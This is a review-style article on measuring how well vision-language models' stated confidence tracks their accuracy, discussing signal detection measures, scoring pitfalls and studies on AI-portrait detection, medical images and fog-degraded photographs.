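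All of this evidence comes from people. Models can differ widely in their average confidence, so the bias could be larger for them. Checking several measures takes little effort. *metasignal* (Ranjan and Makwana, 2026) provides free software that calculates all 17 measures from a list of items, answers and ratings, though only for two-choice tasks.

Some uses of these measures need no correction. For someone choosing a model to rely on, informative confidence is useful whether it comes from good vision or good self-assessment. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues used meta-d′ to help choose which of several image classifiers and VLMs to trust on a task, and the combination was more accurate than the individual models.

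### Questions without two fixed answers

An open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't require the model to choose between two kinds of item, like the broken and healthy wrists, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) therefore rejects meta-d′ for such questions. Instead, it uses a second, yes-or-no question about the model's own answer, and compares how often the model says yes when that answer was right with how often it says yes when it was wrong. These are the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates, and they aren't corrected for how good the model is at the task.

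Cacioli at first tried to keep the M-ratio by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item and the model's answer probability as the rating. But d′ then measures how far apart the confidence of right and wrong answers lies, and meta-d′ measures the same separation from the same table. Their ratio is therefore close to 1 by construction, whether the confidence is good or bad. The remaining differences mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or wrong ones. Cacioli found that this property ranked his models and datasets almost exactly as the M-ratio did, and he withdrew the M-ratio results.

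An earlier experiment shows how misleading such ratios can be. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, put the same 3,000 trivia questions to two copies of Llama-3-8B that differed only in how precisely they stored the model's numbers. On arts questions, the M-ratio was 0.61 in the compressed copy, the lowest of four subjects, and 1.54 in the other, the highest. The type-2 AUROC for arts differed little between the copies (0.71 and 0.68), and ranking the four subjects by AUROC gave the same order in both. Every d′ was below 0.9, and the M-ratio is unstable at low d′, which probably explains why the ratios were so far from 1.

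### Measuring confidence as information

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs no two-choice task. It calculates how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known. The unit of uncertainty is the bit. If a share p of answers is wrong, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when half the answers are wrong and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The mutual information between confidence and correctness is the average drop in this entropy when the confidence becomes known. Dividing it by the original entropy gives a share between 0 and 1:

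information share = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

For example, the two X-ray observers from the previous section were each wrong on 318 of 2,000 images (15.9%), which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. The ideal observer was sure of 1,046 answers, of which 46 were wrong (4.4%), and unsure of 954, of which 272 were wrong (28.5%). The entropy is 0.26 bits among the sure answers and 0.86 among the unsure ones, and the average weighted by the number of answers is 0.55. Knowing the ideal observer's confidence therefore removes 0.08 of the original 0.63 bits.

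| | Ideal observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before confidence is known (bits) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Entropy among sure answers | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Entropy among unsure answers | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Weighted average | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Information gained | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Information share | 13% | 3% |

In small samples, even meaningless confidence ratings seem to carry some information by chance. Cacioli estimated this chance amount by shuffling the ratings among the answers 2,000 times, and subtracted it from the measured amount.

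The information share ranks the two observers correctly, but the ideal observer scores only 13% even though it uses all its evidence. The score also rises with d′. Suppose an ideal observer says "sure" whenever its evidence is more than one standard deviation from the criterion. It scores 4% with a d′ of 1, 13% with a d′ of 2 and 24% with a d′ of 3. The information share therefore doesn't separate skill at seeing from skill at judging one's own seeing. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the models in the same order as the type-2 AUROC.

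The share still describes reasonably well how useful a model's confidence is. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions. The share was highest for the base version of Llama-3-8B, at 30%, and lowest for Gemma-2, at 15%. When he kept only the half of the answers with the highest probability, Llama's accuracy rose from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. The models with higher shares gained more.

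### Errors in the scoring

A second correction to Cacioli's study concerned how the answers were marked, not the choice of measure. A program had compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The wordier model therefore looked less accurate than it was, and correct answers it had given with high confidence were counted as confident errors.

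After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and it fell from first to third in the information ranking. He had also reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. On the corrected data, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. The new program still makes some errors. Of the answers it still rejects, people judged 18% to be correct.

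Errors in marking answers right or wrong affect any measure of type-2 sensitivity, because it is calculated as if those labels were correct. Free descriptions of images are at least as hard to mark as trivia answers. Having the model choose from fixed options, one of which is known to be correct, largely avoids the problem.

### Confidence that bunches on a few numbers

Models use few of the values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78–92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

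Ratings still clustered near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100, and models still tended to give round numbers when the range had unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. Dai and Wang report that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results than one from 0 to 100, raising GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95. This improvement is doubtful because they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence of right and wrong answers, as Cacioli had in the work he withdrew, but the evidence for bunching doesn't depend on that calculation.

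Bunching creates ties, which pull the type-2 AUROC towards 0.5, and leaves few ratings for estimating the meta-d′ thresholds. Rahnev's rule would exclude Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on the wrist X-rays, where it reported 90 almost every time. Those results can't support a precise M-ratio, but they are still worth reporting because they show that the model's stated confidence is useless on those images.

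### The wording of the question

A model can give different answers to "Is there a pattern in the image?" and "Is there a visible structure in the image?", although a person who understands the task will usually treat them as the same question. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used 25 different wordings to ask eight small open VLMs about patches of faint visual noise. The InternVL2.5 models' answers changed a lot with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's were more stable. Stable answers alone don't show that a model sees well, since a model that always says yes is also stable.

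In signal detection theory, rewording a prompt can change sensitivity (d′), the criterion or both. Servajean and Servajean deliberately moved the criterion by telling models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion ranged from −1.2 to 1.0, depending on which answer the prompt described as risky. That shift is a sensible response to the instruction, but d′ also changed in some cases, by up to 41% for GPT-5 on the missing-word task. Researchers therefore can't assume that changing a prompt leaves sensitivity unchanged.

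Pooling answers to differently worded prompts causes a further error. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 with two wordings, but a criterion of −1 with the first and 1 with the second. Its hit rates are 98% and 50%, and its false-alarm rates are 50% and 2%. Pooling the answers gives a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26%, and a d′ of only 1.28. Since d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio, the ratio is also wrong. Calculating the measures for each wording separately and then averaging them avoids this error.

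### How much each model can see

The same image can be much harder for one model than for another. Psychologists have long measured such differences between people by making a pattern fainter until the person can no longer see it, or by making two images more alike until the person can no longer tell them apart.

Contrast sensitivity describes how faint a pattern can be before an observer misses it. It varies with how fine the pattern is, and people are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness. For each degree of fineness, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed the models images at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether there was a pattern. They fitted a curve to the share of yes answers and took the contrast at which it reached 50% as the threshold. No model matched people in both the shape and the level of the resulting sensitivity curve. The correlation with the human curve ranged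 from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model of the same family. For two InternVL3 models, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell furthest when the researchers removed or disturbed detail at the fineness where the curve showed the model was most sensitive.

However, a threshold of 50% yes answers depends on both the model's sensitivity and its criterion, and the fitted curve assumes that the model never says yes to a blank image. A model that says yes to 2% of blank images has a d′ of 2.1 at its threshold, while one that says yes to 30% of them has a d′ of only 0.5. The second model may appear to see fainter patterns simply because it says yes more readily.

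A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer can detect. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured it for 20 VLMs and 12 people. They showed each model an original image beside increasingly distorted versions and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. The threshold was the first level at which the model answered yes and continued to do so at the next levels. The table gives some of the average thresholds on a scale of 50 levels, where lower is better.

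| Observer | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 19.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.5 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42.6 | 34.5 | 43.6 | 34.7 |

These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. But they do show that no single ranking holds for every kind of distortion. Qwen2-VL-7B noticed blur almost as early as people did but needed a much larger change in contrast than they did. Applying the same blur or darkening to every model therefore doesn't make the task equally hard for each.

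The thresholds also depend on more than vision. When the question named the type of distortion, four models noticed blur at a level 38% lower on average. Several small models often gave incomplete answers, which counted as failures to notice and raised their thresholds. Pairs of identical images would show how often a model reports a difference when there is none, serving the same purpose as blank images in the contrast test.

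### A matched-performance test with images

A fair comparison of how well two VLMs judge their own vision can start with a two-choice task whose correct answer is certain, such as whether a patch of stripes tilts left or right. A program can produce thousands of different images at one level of difficulty, half tilting each way. Each trial needs a new image because a model may give the same answer every time it sees the same one, so variation between images has to replace the noise in human vision.

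The researcher next tunes the difficulty separately for each model, using contrast thresholds and just-noticeable differences to choose a starting point. The researcher tests several contrast levels around that point and picks the one at which the model's d′ is between about 1.5 and 2 (77–84% correct for an unbiased observer). This range follows Rahnev's advice to keep d′ above 1 and avoids near-perfect scores. A staircase can find the level, but the main test should stay at one level, because mixing difficulties inflates the M-ratio. The main test should also use new images and measure d′ again, since chance may have influenced which level was chosen in the pilot.

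If the two models have the same d′ and neither favours one answer, a difference in type-2 AUROC can't come from a difference in sensitivity. But matching d′ means showing the better model fainter images, and the faintness itself may lower its confidence. A second test can check for this by giving both models the same images. Their d′ will then differ, so the comparison has to rely on the M-ratio and meta-noise. Agreement between the two tests would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

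The number of errors limits the precision more than the number of images does. A model that is right on 95% of 200 images makes only ten errors. If its true type-2 AUROC is 0.70, a standard approximation puts the measured value between about 0.56 and 0.84. With 1,000 images and 84% accuracy, the model makes 160 errors and the range narrows to about 0.66–0.74. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences for the sentiment task because the models made so few errors on it. With images, making the task harder usually takes less work than adding more of them.

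A pilot should check whether the model uses the whole rating scale. If it does, a few levels are enough. Where the answer probability is available, researchers can analyse it alongside the stated confidence, since it has few ties. The main test should use several wordings, swap the order of the two options, and report results separately for each version. If one model beats the other with some wordings and loses with the rest, the results don't show that either is better at judging its own vision.

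The results should include d′, the criterion, meta-d′, the M-ratio, the type-2 AUROC, the number of errors and the distribution of ratings. Without the type-1 figures (d′ and the criterion), a reader can mistake a change in vision for a change in self-assessment. Suppose a developer retrains a model and its M-ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Meta-d′ could have risen from 1 to 1.33 while d′ stayed at 2, or d′ could have fallen from 2 to 1.5 while meta-d′ stayed at 1. In the second case, the model sees worse than before and its confidence is no more informative.

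## Is a model's stated confidence higher when it has read an image correctly?

On clear images, some recent models state noticeably more confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. Most models tested before July 2026 show a smaller gap or none, though the results depend heavily on the task. A gap doesn't prove that the model used the image, since a model can be both right and confident for other reasons.

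### Real and AI-made portraits

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, by Kim and colleagues, is the largest comparison of recent models with people. The study used 66 faces, each in three versions: a real photograph, a copy made by ChatGPT-4o and a copy made by Imagen 3, a Google image generator. After seeing four labelled examples, observers viewed one portrait at a time and answered "real" or "AI". The 1,667 adults judged 20 portraits each. The 19 models, 14 tested in June 2026 and five newer ones in July, each judged all 198 portraits and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer.

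People were right 85% of the time. Their d′ fell from 2.33 among people in their 20s to 0.87 among people in their 60s, but their criterion stayed close to zero at every age. The best June models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, had a d′ of 2.42, about the same as people in their 20s. Two July models did much better: GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 and Claude Fable 5 had 3.41.

Models leaned towards one answer far more than people did. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 87% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick labelled only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as AI-made. Claude Fable 5 correctly labelled all 132 AI-made portraits but also labelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-made. Its accuracy, with real and AI-made portraits weighted equally, was 88.6%. That was no better than the accuracy of people in their 20s, even though its d′ was far higher.

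Kim and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. Overconfidence is a model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy. Resolution is its average stated confidence when right minus its average stated confidence when wrong, so a resolution of zero means the model states the same average confidence for correct and incorrect answers.

| | June 2026 (14 models) | July 2026 (5 models) |
|---|---|---|
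| Highest d′ | 2.42 | 3.41 |
| Criterion (negative values lean towards "AI") | −1.10 to +1.45 | −0.97 and +0.44 for the two best models |
| Overconfidence, in points | −6.8 to +29 | −5.7 to +3.3 |
| Resolution, in points | −4.1 to +7.8, mostly within 2 of zero | up to +12.4 |

Most of the June models were therefore about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The highest resolutions in July were 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 9.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

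### Are models getting better at judging themselves?

Kim and colleagues conclude that metacognition is improving in the newest models. But d′ rose at the same time, and they didn't calculate meta-d′, so some of the improvement may come from better vision.

Llama 4 Maverick was overconfident, with an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol was more confident, at about 93%, but better calibrated, mainly because it read the images correctly more often (93% of the time).

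A model's resolution can be roughly compared with that of an ideal observer, which has no bias and always states its true probability of being right. The ideal observer's resolution would be about 7 points with a d′ of 1, 16 points with a d′ of 2 and 21 points with a d′ of 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the June model with the highest resolution, had a d′ of about 2.2, judging by its accuracy on real and AI-made portraits. It scored 7.8 points, while an ideal observer with that d′ would score about 17. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.5, compared with 21 for the ideal observer. Both models scored less than half of the ideal, and Sol's better vision is enough to explain its small lead over Sonnet.

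The evidence for real improvement is stronger for typical models than for the best ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of only 1 would have a resolution of 7 points, so poor vision can't fully explain why most June models were near zero. Their stated confidence must have left out information that their answers contained, and at least three of the July models left out less of it.

These numbers come from few errors, 18 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 by Claude Fable 5. All of Fable's errors were real photographs that it called AI, so its "real" answers were never wrong. If it stated higher confidence whenever it answered "real", it would get a positive resolution even if its confidence was no higher on correct "AI" answers than on mistaken ones.

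The answers were also unstable. Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labelled examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on 26% of the portraits. Some of this was random variation, because between 1.5% and 11.6% of the answers changed when they gave four of the June models exactly the same prompt again.

Resolution also depends on how widely a model spreads its ratings. A model that always gives a confidence of 90 when right and 89 when wrong has a resolution of only 1 point, even though its ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Type-2 AUROC would show this separation. Kim and colleagues have released every answer with its confidence, including those from the repeated tests, so other researchers could calculate both type-2 AUROC and meta-d′.

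The study can't show whether people are better than models at recognising their own errors. People gave a single confidence rating, on a five-point scale, after judging all 20 portraits. Those who gave higher ratings tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.38. So people had some idea of how good they were compared with others, which could come from knowing that they have sharp eyes or spend a lot of time online. But a single rating can't show whether a person was more confident about the portraits they got right.

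### The reasons models give

Models also wrote a sentence explaining each answer, which might help a reader judge whether the model really saw something. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini sort 3,738 explanations by the visual cues they mentioned, without telling it which answers were correct.

The models cited skin that looked too smooth in 49% of their explanations, more often than any other feature. Answers that cited it were 24 points more accurate than average on AI-made portraits and 78 points less accurate on real ones. Answers that cited a natural or realistic look were 17 points more accurate than average on real portraits and 73 points less accurate on AI-made ones. The models mostly described a face as too smooth when they had classified it as AI-made and as natural when they had classified it as real, whether or not they were right.

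Some of this is unavoidable, because any observer who answers "AI" will give a reason for thinking so. It is more useful to compare explanations for the same answer. Among "AI" answers, those that mentioned smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. Among "real" answers, those that mentioned skin texture were right 26 points more often. Calling the face natural or realistic made little or no difference (3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 13). Specific cues are therefore a better guide to whether an answer is right than general impressions are.

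The prompt asked for the answer first, then the confidence and then the explanation. The explanation therefore came too late to affect the answer, unless the model had reasoned about the portrait before it started to answer.

None of the models' explanations, including the hundreds that accompanied wrong answers, expressed doubt or mentioned intuition. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the 49% of people who reported relying on a feeling, but the comparison is weak. People ticked items on a list, and the relevant item was an overall unsettling feeling, which isn't quite an admission of uncertainty. A software fault had also ticked nearly every box for 12% of the participants. The models had only one short sentence in which to explain themselves, and they had already given their confidence as a number.

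### Sketches and medical images

An older experiment gives a fairer comparison with people, because one of the models was as accurate as they were. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 164 people on a game like Pictionary in May and June 2024. The players guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, rated their confidence in each guess, and estimated their total score before and after the game. Each model played 30 times.

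| | Correct guesses | Estimate before | Estimate after | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |

ChatGPT-4's confidence separated its right guesses from its wrong ones about as well as people's confidence did, and a difference in accuracy can't explain the similarity. But the sketches varied in difficulty, which can inflate type-2 AUROC, and ChatGPT-4 and people tended to be confident about the same words (correlation 0.88). Gemini's score is much less certain because the model guessed only about 28 of 600 correctly.

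Gemini's results also show that the two kinds of accuracy in confidence can differ widely. It recognised about one of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14 of the 20, yet its confidence ratings still tended to be higher for its few correct guesses.

Playing the game made people's estimates more accurate and both models' estimates less accurate. In a later text-only quiz by Cash and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku made better estimates after the quiz than before it, while people did not improve. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, is therefore too general when it takes results like those from the game as evidence that language models, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence in light of how well they have just done.

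Medical images give less consistent results. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, the study of children's wrists in which Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always reported 90, neither of two other models from 2024 was more confident when it was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong. GPT-4o's was 56.1 when it was right and 65.4 when it was wrong. GPT-4o gave high numbers to most of its "yes" answers and low numbers to most of its "no" answers, so it may have been reporting how likely a fracture was, not how sure it was of its answer. When the study treated the numbers as confidence in the answer, they identified fractures no better than chance.

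Models from 2025 did better on ultrasound cases. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had up to five images, a few words about the patient and five possible answers. The models answered each case 20 times and stated their confidence every time. The study compared stated confidence with consistency, the share of the 20 runs that gave the most common answer. A third score multiplied an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. For example, an answer chosen in 12 of the 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% would score 48.

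| Model | Accuracy of first answer | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of consistency | AUROC of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the least informative stated confidence. Better vision usually raises type-2 AUROC, so Gemini's accuracy doesn't explain its low score. The consistency of its answers did distinguish right ones from wrong ones, so useful information was available that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

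With only 94 cases, most differences between models are uncertain. The 95% interval for stated confidence runs from 0.44 to 0.63 for Gemini and 0.61 to 0.83 for GPT-5. The cases test medical knowledge as well as vision, and a single confidence score doesn't separate the two.

### Confidence across tasks

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether overconfidence depends on the kind of task. It tests models from 2024 and 2025 on university-level questions, videos, factual questions and mathematics, all involving images. The models reasoned step by step before stating their confidence. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the tests.

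| Model | University-level questions: accuracy | ECE | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 0.05 | 56% | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 69% | 0.17 | 52% | 0.33 |
| o1 | 70% | 0.25 | 51% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.32 | 43% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54% | 0.39 | 41% | 0.58 |

Most of the models were badly overconfident, especially in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 was a clear exception. Its accuracy doesn't explain this, since o1 was nearly as accurate but had about four to five times the calibration error. Xuan and colleagues think o3 was better calibrated because it and o4-mini can work with the image while they reason, whereas o1 reasons only in text. That may be right, but o3 and o4-mini were the only models tested that could do this, both are from OpenAI, and o4-mini was still far too confident in mathematics.

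Calibration alone doesn't show whether a model is more confident when it is right, but comparing tasks gives some indication, because a model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. In the video test, o3 was right on 75% of the questions about what a video showed and on 42% of those that applied its content to a new problem. Its ECE was below 0.10 on both, so its average confidence must have been at least 67% on the easier questions and at most 51% on the harder ones. GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy, but its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.55. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was above 95% on both kinds of question. So o3 was less confident on the harder kind, but this doesn't show whether, within either kind, it was less confident on the questions it got wrong.

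Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems in two forms, for instance a mathematical function as a graph or as an equation. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.01 for text and 0.35 for images. It solved 60% of the image versions, which again implies an average confidence of about 95% if it was overconfident throughout. Its confidence was nearly as high for graphs as for equations, although it was much worse at reading graphs. Most of the other models were also much worse calibrated on the image versions, but o3 had an ECE of 0.09 for images and 0.08 for text.

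Asking about the image separately helped a little. In a two-step prompt, the model first described the image and rated its confidence in the description. It then solved the problem and stated its confidence in the answer, taking the first rating into account. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this lowered the ECE over all the problems from 0.43 to 0.37 and raised accuracy from 54% to 57%. The higher accuracy could account for about half of the drop in ECE, and the model remained very overconfident.

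In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared VLMs with the text-only language models inside them, using questions that came both with and without an image. The VLMs gave fewer correct answers but were also less confident, so their confidence matched their accuracy better. Xuan and colleagues' apparently opposite finding about the effect of images is compatible with this result, because it came from comparing different inputs to the same model rather than different models.

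### Stated confidence compared with other signals

The ultrasound study suggests that repeated answers can be more informative than stated confidence. Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison with three small open models, the oldest from 2023, and added answer probability. They reduced every signal to "certain" or "uncertain" and counted how often "certain" went with a right answer or "uncertain" with a wrong one. The table gives the results on 500 basic questions about photographs, the test that depends most directly on vision.

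| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DeepSeek-VL2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "certain" or "uncertain" | 58% | 41% | 28% |
| Model states a probability, with a fitted cut-off | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Answer probability, with a fitted cut-off | 60% | 71% | 63% |
| Agreement between repeated answers, with a fitted cut-off | 57% | 71% | 65% |

The comparison in the first row is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, which does much worse there than the other signals. Ding and colleagues used separate data to choose the best cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain" for answer probability and repeated answers, but not for stated confidence. When they did the same for a stated probability, most of the gap disappeared for DeepSeek-VL2 and about two thirds of it for LLaVA-1.5. The models' stated confidence therefore did contain some information, and much of the gap arose because they said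 "certain" too readily.

The scores should also be compared with a baseline, because a model that is usually wrong can score well by rejecting every answer. LLaVA-1.5 provided such a baseline when it rejected all its answers after the prompt told it that its answer was probably wrong. Rejecting everything matched the outcome 90% of the time on a set of difficult factual questions, 68% on university-level questions and 58% on basic questions about photographs. Agreement between repeated answers scored 90%, 67% and 71%. Agreement was therefore informative only on the photograph questions, where it beat the baseline, even though its highest score was on the factual questions.

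When a model states its confidence can also matter. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was both wrong and certain in 14% of cases when it gave its answer and confidence together, and in 67% when it answered first and judged the answer in a second turn. On the photographs the rate rose from 33% to 43%, and on the university-level questions it hardly changed. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model may treat its earlier answer as evidence that it knows the answer. The wording of the prompt mattered less in a test by Zhang, who asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether certain objects were present in photographs. Two ways of asking for confidence gave AUROCs that differed by up to 0.06.

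### Correct answers that don't depend on the image

All these studies compare confidence on right and wrong answers, but a right answer doesn't always come from reading the image correctly. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested this by masking the relevant part of chest X-rays. A correct answer counted as grounded in the image if it changed when that part was hidden, and as ungrounded if it stayed the same.

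Most of the correct answers were ungrounded. Qwen3-VL-32B gave 268 ungrounded correct answers and 57 grounded ones. Its average answer probability was higher for the ungrounded answers (94%) than for the grounded ones (82%). Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B showed smaller differences in the same direction.

The way the study sorted the answers probably explains part of this. An answer the model only just preferred will change more easily when something is hidden, so the grounded group will tend to contain less certain answers. The study also measured answer probability, and stated confidence might behave differently. Even so, high confidence in a correct answer did not show that these models had relied on the relevant part of the X-ray.

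Zhang found something similar for stated confidence. He asked six models questions about objects in photographs, then compared their stated confidence with a score for how strongly each answer depended on the image. The correlation was below 0.10 for every model. Stated confidence can therefore help predict whether an answer is right, even though it is a very poor measure of how much the model used the image.

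## Does a model lower its confidence or decline to answer when the image gets worse?

Making an image worse in controlled steps is the most direct test of whether a model's confidence depends on visual evidence. Only the image changes, and the experimenter knows how much evidence each step removes. Once none is left, the model can only guess, so a well-calibrated model choosing between four options should report about 25% confidence.

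Small VLMs mostly fail this test when they have to give a number. Several do much better when they can decline to answer, especially if the option to decline mentions that the image is unclear.

### Fog measured in metres

Most researchers degrade images with software that offers five levels of severity. These levels have no physical unit, so level 3 in one program may be quite different from level 3 in another. Fauzan and Surya instead used a physical model of fog and set its density by the visibility in metres.

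Fog weakens the light that comes from an object and adds a pale light of its own. For an object z metres away, the camera receives:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βz)

J is the light that would arrive in clear air, t is the share of the object's light that gets through, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is its density. Visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Since e^(−3.912) is 0.02, V equals 3.912/β.

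The typical scene in the study was 13.8 metres deep. At that distance, 42% of an object's light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres, and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. A program estimated the distances from each photograph, so the visibilities in metres are only as accurate as its estimates of scale.

Fauzan and Surya took 1,000 photographs containing a vehicle or another outdoor object and added fog at eight levels, halving the visibility each time from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object, so that the box stayed visible, and asked which of four options the object was.

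The study tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters and recorded each model's answer, the answer's probability, the model's stated confidence, and whether it declined when a separate prompt allowed it to. That prompt added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and another version offered "I don't know" instead. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on 400 of the photographs.

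| Visibility | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 94% | 12% | 3% |
| 31.3 m | 93% | 98% | 92% | 26% | 12% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 92% | 85% | 64% | 41% |
| 7.8 m | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 88% |
| 3.9 m | 31% | 84% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.95 m | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

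Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence more than any other model on this task, but was still about 30 points too confident in the densest fog. Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence never fell below 90%. InternVL3.5-2B's rose slightly, from 90% on clear images to 93%, and Gemma-4-E2B's stayed at 99% or above. SmolVLM2-2.2B never stated its confidence in a readable form. Its answer probability fell with its accuracy, but was too low even on clear images, where it was 70% and accuracy was 85%.

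Fauzan and Surya told two of the models to report low confidence if the image was too unclear to be sure, but this didn't help. In the densest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B reported an average confidence of 96% and InternVL3.5-2B reported 90%, although both were guessing.

Answer probability was more useful in light fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres. The AUROC was only 0.53 in the densest fog, but every answer there was a guess, so no signal could have done better. The failure in dense fog was that the average answer probability stayed so high.

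### The blind-spot width

To put a number on the delay between losing accuracy and losing confidence, Fauzan and Surya defined a blind-spot width, W. They take the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-image value to chance, and call it V_acc. They do the same for a signal of awareness, such as confidence, and call that visibility V_aware. For the rate of declining, the halfway point lies between its clear-image value and 100%. Then:

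W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

If W is zero, confidence and accuracy fall together. A positive W means confidence falls only in denser fog than accuracy does. If W is 1, or one decade, visibility must drop by another factor of ten after accuracy falls before confidence does too.

For Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy starts at 99% and chance is 25%, so the halfway point is 62%. The table shows 74% at 15.6 metres and 41% at 7.8 metres, and interpolating between them gives a V_acc of 12.1 metres. Answer probability would have to fall to about 62% as well, but it never went below 84%. Its V_aware must therefore be below 1.95 metres, where the test ended:

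W ≥ log₁₀(12.1 / 1.95) = log₁₀(6.2) = 0.79

For all four confident models, after accuracy reached its halfway point, visibility had to fall by a further factor of at least 6.2 before answer probability reached its halfway point.

The factor of 6.2 mostly reflects where the test stopped. Fauzan and Surya also showed the models a plain grey image with only the red box on it. The four confident models had average answer probabilities of 69–84%, about the same as in the densest fog and still above their halfway points. Thicker fog would therefore not have brought their confidence down to the halfway point, so W has no finite value for them. The full curves are more informative than W, which can also depend on very small differences. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence had to fall to 60% to count as having dropped, and it fell only to 61%.

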